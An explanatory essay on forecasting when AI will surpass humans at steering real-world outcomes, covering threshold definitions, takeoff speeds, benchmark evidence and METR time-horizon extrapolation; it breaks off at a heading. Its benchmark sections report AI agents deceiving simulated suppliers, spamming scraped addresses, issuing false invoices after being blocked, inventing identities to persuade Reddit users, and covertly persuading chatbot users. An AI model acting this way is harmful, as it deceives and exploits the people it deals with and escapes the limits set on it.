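# When AI will surpass humans at steering real-world outcomes, and the case for single-digit years

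## What it means to be superhuman at steering outcomes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best people do. Chess computers reached that level in the 1990s, with little effect on life outside chess. Being superhuman at steering outcomes is a far wider threshold. Steering outcomes means choosing and carrying out actions that bring the world into a chosen state despite obstacles, surprises and opponents. Examples include winning a lawsuit, getting a new drug to patients and taking customers from a rival. An AI decisively better than people at this would have the advantage wherever people make plans and other people get in the way. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters concluded that AI could come close to this as early as 2027, and others objected. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use one word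 for different events, a confusion that giving the events separate names would remove.

### Predicting and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares split intelligence into two kinds of work, predicting and steering. Predicting is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is acting to bring about a chosen outcome. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have very little in common inside, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, whatever mechanism does it.

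A student taking an exam on pricing has to work out the right answer, which doesn't change while she thinks. The owner of a company has to set an actual price, and then conditions change. A competitor undercuts her, a supplier goes bankrupt, and a plan that was sound in March is wrong by June. The owner needs most of what the student knows, but she also has to notice that things have gone wrong, decide which problem to deal with first, and keep at it for years without an answer key.

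The supplement gives its own two examples of systems that beat almost any individual at one narrow task. The stock market is good at prediction. Today's Microsoft share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. Stockfish, a chess program, is good at steering the board to a position where it has won by checkmate, whatever a human opponent tries.

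Predictions can be scored objectively, using the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If her score were simply that probability, she would do best by exaggerating. When she believes rain has an 80 percent chance, announcing 100 percent earns her 0.8 on average, while announcing 80 percent earns only 0.68. If she is scored on the logarithm of the probability instead, honesty gives her the best average score. She then loses one point if she gave what happened a probability of one half, two points for a quarter, three for an eighth, and infinitely many for zero. Developers train language models to predict with this rule. Two predictors that both improve by it will drift toward the same predictions, since they are scored against the same reality.

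Skill at steering can only be measured against a chosen goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as though it had probabilities about the world and a utility function, which sets how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. Evidence can correct the probabilities but does not determine the utility function.

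Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition of intelligence assumes the book's conclusion. That may be a fair complaint about the extinction thesis, which depends on where AI would steer, but it matters less for predicting when AI will acquire the skill. As the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement notes, an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil wants to go. The assumption that steering is a single skill is more doubtful. Stockfish is superb at steering chess games but can't steer anything else. Whether ability at coding or research carries over to negotiation and logistics is an open question, and anyone forecasting general steering has to take a view on it.

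Prediction and steering also overlap in practice. Someone who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to build an apparatus, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. AI research also involves steering, because researchers have limited computing power and must choose which experiments to run. An AI that took over AI research would therefore already be steering outcomes, though only within a laboratory.

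Chess also helps define "decisively". On a companion page, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they could not predict Stockfish 17's moves in a game against them but could easily predict that it would win. By extension, an AI is decisively superhuman at some kind of outcome-steering when an informed onlooker would bet on it against able human opponents without knowing how it would win.

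### A ladder of thresholds

Hardly anyone forecasts "superhuman steering" under that name. Forecasters date thresholds that are easier to pin down, and many of them borrow from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its members define the coding threshold in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the next two in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). For the bottom of the ladder, and for a demanding version of the top, there is Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

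| Threshold | What the AI has to do | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, or AGI | Match the median person on most cognitive tasks | General |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Code so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI research only |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do research so well that the company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research only |
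| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | General |
| Superintelligence, or ASI | Be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks; for Genewein and colleagues, outperform large organizations of experts | General |

AI may not reach these rungs in order. Current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a company could have an Automated Coder before any AI matches the median person across all tasks. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many things when it appears. An SAR might be hopeless at running a hospital, but it matters to the wider question because it could help build an AI that can run one.

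The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes the loose "would rather" test stricter by limiting the resources an AI can use. Without such limits, an AI could pass even if it were ruinously expensive to run. An Automated Coder, dropped into a present-day AI project, must do the coding as fast as human coders without AI would, using 5 percent of the project's computing power. An SAR must also match a staff made up entirely of copies of the top human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, using another 1 percent. TED-AI must be able to automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

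The word "remote" excludes a lot of steering that requires physical work, permits, or people who trust whoever is asking. TED-AI is therefore a threshold for general steering only to the extent that steering can be done remotely. The group also describes its model's step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

Definitions differ most at the highest capability levels. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best human by twice the margin by which the best human exceeds the median professional. It applies the same ratio to a level that covers only research, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, and measures that gap in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher were three standard deviations above its median researcher, this AI would be nine above the median.

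Genewein and colleagues compare AI with groups of people instead. They see little sense in comparing it with one person, since a single AI may run as millions of copies at once. Their standard requires an AI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't win by building a superintelligence and handing it the problem. An AI that beat every individual expert alive but lost to a large research field would not meet the standard.

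The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" more broadly, counting even an SAR as a form of it in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). A system could therefore meet his definition while falling some way short of the one Genewein and colleagues use.

### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated threshold. Takeoff is the period between two thresholds, usually from roughly human-level AI to decisively superhuman AI. "Single-digit years" can mean either that superhuman AI will exist before 2036 or that superintelligence will follow human-level AI within ten years, whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2060. Someone can consistently hold one of these views and reject the other.

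The idea that the second interval might be short goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion".

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave takeoff speeds their usual names. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarizes them, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow, so a five-year takeoff is slow by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's. They also count a takeoff as finished either when AI far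 exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all the economically productive work. The second could come much later, since companies would have to adopt the AI first.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the speed of AI takeoff by world output rather than by how clever machines are. He defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include several years of world economic growth unlike anything in modern history before the first one-year doubling.

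AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether anything faster than that had happened before. It searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for times when output doubled in *n* years without first having completed a doubling in 4*n* years. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The figures for those periods are sparse. If they are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, though only in economies where people did the inventing.

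Christiano's test might not show the transition until after it has happened, because output measures what the economy has absorbed. A company could have an AI that steers outcomes far better than people but keep it in the laboratory or use it only for research, and world output would barely change.

The length of a takeoff also depends on where you start measuring. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three years. His estimate starts when AI takes over coding in one industry, which may happen before or after AI reaches human level in general. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the GPT-4 era, describes a stage at which AI modestly exceeds people on almost all economically meaningful tasks. Its guess is that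 this stage would last years, if not decades.

Timelines and takeoff speed may also be linked. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, runs in which AI arrived early tended to have fast takeoffs too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, doubted that this was right. He suggested that if AI takes a long time to arrive, the world will have accumulated so much computing hardware that takeoff could be extremely fast.

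### How to read a forecast

A median of 2032 means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. It does not mean that 2032 is the most likely year. In Lifland's December 2025 personal forecast for full automation of coding, since superseded, the 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median mid-2032 and the 90th percentile 2085. The 10th percentile was five years before the median, and the 90th was more than fifty years after it. Long tails like this are common in technology forecasts because there is a limit to how soon something can happen but hardly any limit to how late. In a forecast this lopsided, the most likely year is usually before the median, and the average would be well after it.

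In the same forecast, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for shortages of training data that the model left out. The adjusted date, which the AI Futures Project calls the "all-things-considered" view, is the one to quote as Lifland's opinion.

A probability by a date and a median date are both points on the same cumulative probability curve, so "fifty percent by the end of 2028" and "median at the end of 2028" mean the same thing. A forecaster who gives thirty percent by that date thinks the event will probably not have happened by then, and is not refuted if it has not. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many forecasts, scored with something like the logarithmic rule.

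Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues gave their November 2026 dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning that neither companies nor governments choose to hold frontier AI back. To turn a conditional probability into an overall one, a forecaster has to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose she gives 60 percent by some date if nobody slows down, 10 percent if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has one chance in four. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 percent. The condition matters here because Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown themselves, and published their dates along with a call for an industry-wide pause.

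The choice of threshold matters more than any of this. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, and 2116 for when all human occupations could be fully automated. These sound like nearly the same event, and if machines were better at every task, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before every occupation could be automated. Some of the gap must come from respondents not having thought the questions through. Still, a newspaper could report either year as what the experts believe.

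Careful forecasters can also publish dates that are years apart because they are forecasting different milestones. Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both have a median of mid-2028 for an SAR, mid-2029 for TED-AI, and 2034 for an AI that outperforms large organizations of experts. Ana worries most about when AI research will stop needing people, so she publishes 2028. Ben thinks "superintelligence" should mean the last of the three, so he publishes 2034. Each would give the other's date if asked the other's question. A third forecaster, Clara, also publishes 2028 for an SAR, but she expects research skill to transfer poorly to the rest of the world and puts TED-AI at 2040. She and Ana disagree about TED-AI by more than a decade, even though they published the same year.

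## How well AI steers real outcomes today

Existing AI systems offer some early evidence on how well research skill carries over to the wider world, the question on which Ana and Clara disagreed. Researchers have tested these systems on tasks with different amounts of outside interference, from none in proving theorems to a great deal in keeping a shop in business.

### Mathematics

Proving a mathematical conjecture is about as well specified as a task can be, because the goal is clear and a competent person or a computer can check the result. The conjecture doesn't change while someone works on it, nobody is trying to prevent the proof, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power.

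AI went from incompetent to superhuman at mathematics in about three years. In 2023, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps mainly ones that nobody had tried hard to solve. That autumn an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI also released hundreds of other results, including some that leading specialists had failed to reach for decades.

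AI is especially strong at the parts of mathematics that involve the most checking, such as finding counterexamples, and weaker at building new theories. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, but the missing ability matters for steering outcomes, because a famous conjecture is a goal that someone else has already chosen as worthwhile.

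In a follow-up conversation, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

### Paid freelance work

A video editor has to satisfy a client, and a proof checker can't verify that. To measure this kind of work, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them real freelance jobs, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

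An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished product. Three evaluators compare the product with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators marked 46 percent of all the AI deliverables as poor quality, 36 percent as incomplete and 18 percent as having corrupted files. The incomplete work included eight-second videos for clients who wanted eight minutes.

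By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 percent, reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for the model of that name. That is more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent. Human level on this test is probably below 100 percent. The professional's own file passes by definition, but a second freelancer given the same briefs would presumably fail a few. Even so, the best AI still fails more than half the time at work people do for a living.

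Scores like these also depend on how hard the designers make the test. The best model scored 12 percent in the same month on *GDPx* (2026), a benchmark by Kan, Megalaa and Patel that covers chip design, law, trading and other high-value fields.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that matters at least as much for steering as the work it tests. To make the test repeatable, it excludes projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could score 100 percent and still be unable to win a client, or to notice three weeks into a project that the client wants something else.

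### Persuasion

Persuasion involves another person, who may disagree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and rated it again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters returned after practising with the same AI in two four-hour sessions, and the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human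 persuaders, and none was larger than the AI's average effect.

The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its arguments. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and conversations with more claims changed more minds. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. The advantage is still real, since nobody outside a laboratory slows an AI down to typing speed, but it depends on the other person continuing to read.

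In the fourth experiment, which tested behavior, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of a few pence may not predict how people make real donations. Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to roughly nothing.

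In two surveys with 19,145 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can shift political views when the subject has to come up naturally. In the study, 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot for ordinary purposes, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Eight weeks of this moved support by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. In another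 group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support by 21 points.

The difference arose mainly because the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news stories and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but 40 percent of users still never saw a mention. A cautious rule also limited the chatbot to raising the subject in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation. An AI free to plan its own campaign might do better, so the experiment doesn't establish an upper limit on covert persuasion.

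Actual campaigns have run into the same problem. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found almost no signs of AI persuasion in the November 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7 percent replied. If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open ones in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the campaign would have gained about one supporter for every 280 people it texted.

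Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect an election.

Linch uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes relationship-building, mass persuasion and deception, and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. AI did better in one experiment, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o, now an old model, post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. By Linch's account, it was more persuasive than about 98 percent of human users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counselor. But those readers had asked to hear arguments, which most voters and customers haven't.

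### Running a business

A business has to find customers and then manage them, its suppliers and its money for months. That is why Anthropic treats a small office shop as a good first test of whether an AI can acquire and manage resources. Most of the published tests come from Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real companies.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, haggle by e-mail, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and angry customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

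GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average, the best result on the leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. That is roughly four times as much, but the estimate is less reliable than results from human players would be.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several agents have vending machines at the same location. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Simulated suppliers can't sue, so some of the skill these scores measure might be useless or counterproductive in a real market.

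The opponents in these games are also other AIs. AI's skill at strategy and negotiation against people is much less well tested, apart from board games such as chess. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that experienced negotiators and salespeople might do better against AI than their debaters did.

Real shops have gone less smoothly. In 2025 Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs points out that it introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Another such machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

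Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run stores and cafés within a year of the first vending machine. A September 2026 Slashdot item describes a visit to the San Francisco store, which had no customers and was losing money fast.

Two tests in late 2026 asked agents to start companies from nothing. In one, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so much e-mail that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

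The second test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used newer models and stricter rules. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. Every company had a bank account, card payments and web hosting (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). The rules banned cold outreach, required delivery within 24 hours, and excluded any product that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

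| Model | Sales, five companies together | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that fifteen real companies run by AI all lost money. The model that came first sold nothing. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, and Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to the article.

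The test can't show that AI is worse than people at starting a business, because it had no human competitors. Seventy-seven hours is hardly enough time for any new company to find customers, and most people given $1,000 and the same rules would probably lose money too. But the result does count against the idea that AI is already decisively better.

### More output, fewer results

People use AI most intensively for real work in software, where there is a similar gap between doing the task and getting the result. Researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

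A large increase in code could lead to a much smaller increase in releases because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes up 36 percent of the work behind a release, and that testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take up the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, each release takes 77 percent as long as before, so the team can release 30 percent more. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. The 36 percent is an assumption chosen to fit the increases in code and releases, and the real causes may be different. For example, some of the new code may not have been worth releasing.

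A limit like this lasts only until AI can also speed up the other steps, such as testing, reviewing and choosing features. Downloads are harder to increase, because they depend on what other people want and how much attention they have.

### Which parts of steering are already superhuman

AI planning is superhuman when the goal is precise and the environment doesn't change, and the mathematical proofs are excellent evidence of this. The vending simulation suggests that AI plans much worse than a skilled person when suppliers cheat and customers complain. That evidence is only moderate, because it comes from one simulation and one estimate of human performance.

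AI is more persuasive than human experts in text conversations that the other person has agreed to have. The evidence for this is very good and comes from large randomized experiments involving experts who had money at stake. AI has not shown the same advantage at getting people to listen to it at all, but the only evidence on this is one field experiment with a deliberately timid chatbot and some campaign anecdotes.

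AI persistence is roughly at human level, but very uneven. The best models in Vending-Bench 2 work at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, and Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5.2 could run loosely defined engineering projects for days. Yet in the Bottleneck Labs test, almost every agent spent most of its 72 hours asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Those agents seem to have found nothing they judged worth doing, which is a different problem from losing track of a long task.

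AI agents are probably still worse than humans at recovering from errors, though the most detailed evidence is old. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the failures in 2025 happened because agents could not check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building plan or playing through a game. The jump to 41.3 percent suggests newer models are better at this, but a total score doesn't show which failures went away. Recovering from a setback also takes judgment. When Qwen's providers blocked its e-mail, it pursued its goal by sending false invoices instead.

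Choosing goals looks like the weakest part. An agent given a large goal such as "make a profit" must choose smaller ones, beginning with what to sell. One of Fable 5.2's choices was same-day printing of funeral programs. The company made two sales and lost $503, more than any of the other fourteen. But there is very little evidence to judge by. A good choice of goal can take years to show results, and the agents in these tests have had a few days, or a simulated year. In mathematics, the only evidence is Ord's observation that AI has not yet been seen to pose deep questions of its own.

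## Extrapolating measured trends to a date

Test results like these show what AI can do at one moment. The simplest way to turn them into a date is to measure the same ability in successive models, draw a line through the measurements, and see when the line crosses a chosen threshold. Most forecasters who do this use the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

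### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began by timing people. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire would, and someone who already knew it would probably be faster.

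Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the result. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

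Here *t* is the task's length for a person, and *h* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the AI's results. When *t* equals *h*, the AI's chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about one hour. Those values imply a *β* of about 0.56, so the curve is very shallow. On this curve, the model would fail more than a quarter of two-hour tasks and pass nearly a third of 48-hour ones.

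A 50 percent chance is also an average over tasks of that length, and a model may reliably pass some and reliably fail others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means that horizons double at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found that recent growth had been faster.

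| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The usual figure of "about four months" is the rate since 2023. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the enlarged set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. But the original tasks also show faster growth in recent years, so the new tasks don't account for all of the speed-up.

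### Whether the test can still measure the best models

By spring 2026 the test was barely hard enough to measure the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the others would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. At this level, a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

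In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As a result, readers could no longer use the chart to distinguish between the best models.

METR tried again in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which gives results from a new set of tests, including much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that performance on tasks that need judgment lags behind coding.

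The slope of the line is much more trustworthy than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timed workers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, but that error would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could also be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

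### The formula and what it gives

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time left until a chosen horizon is:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. A common target is a work-year, or about 2,000 hours. METR first estimated Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which leaves 7.1 doublings. These would take 28 months at four months per doubling, or 50 months at seven. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake and lowered its estimate to 12 hours, which adds one to two months.

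| Success rate | Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 7.1 | 28 months (mid-2028) | 50 months (spring 2030) |
| 50%, corrected | 12 hours | 7.4 | 30 months (August 2028) | 52 months (mid-2030) |
| 80% | 1 hour | 11.0 | 44 months (late 2029) | 77 months (mid-2032) |

Every date in the table is before 2036, which is why the method appeals to people who expect single-digit timelines. The dates would stay before 2036 even if the starting point were far off. With a four-month doubling time, the extrapolation takes 30 months from the central estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, 34 months from the bottom of its confidence interval (5.3 hours), and 20 months from the top (66 hours).

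The definition of a year matters about as much. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, extends the seven-month trend and expects AI to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. The formula gives dates that late if a year means 8,760 calendar hours, which is about two doublings more than 2,000 working hours.

Requiring 80 percent success adds 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. The stricter standard is usually more relevant to steering outcomes, because plans have parts that depend on each other. If a company's plan needs four year-long projects to succeed and each has an independent 50 percent chance, the whole plan has a 6 percent chance, compared with 41 percent if each project has an 80 percent chance. Even 80 percent is too low for some tasks, which Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the measure's limits (2026), says become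 worth automating at 98 percent or more. He adds that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, more than METR's whole set contained.

Forecasters who relied on the trend have guessed both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen a reasonably strong case for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were greatly increasing one kind of training. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no big jumps. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, noted that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her own median to 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at half her forecast, and by March she thought the forecast was much too low.

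### Whether growth should be faster than exponential

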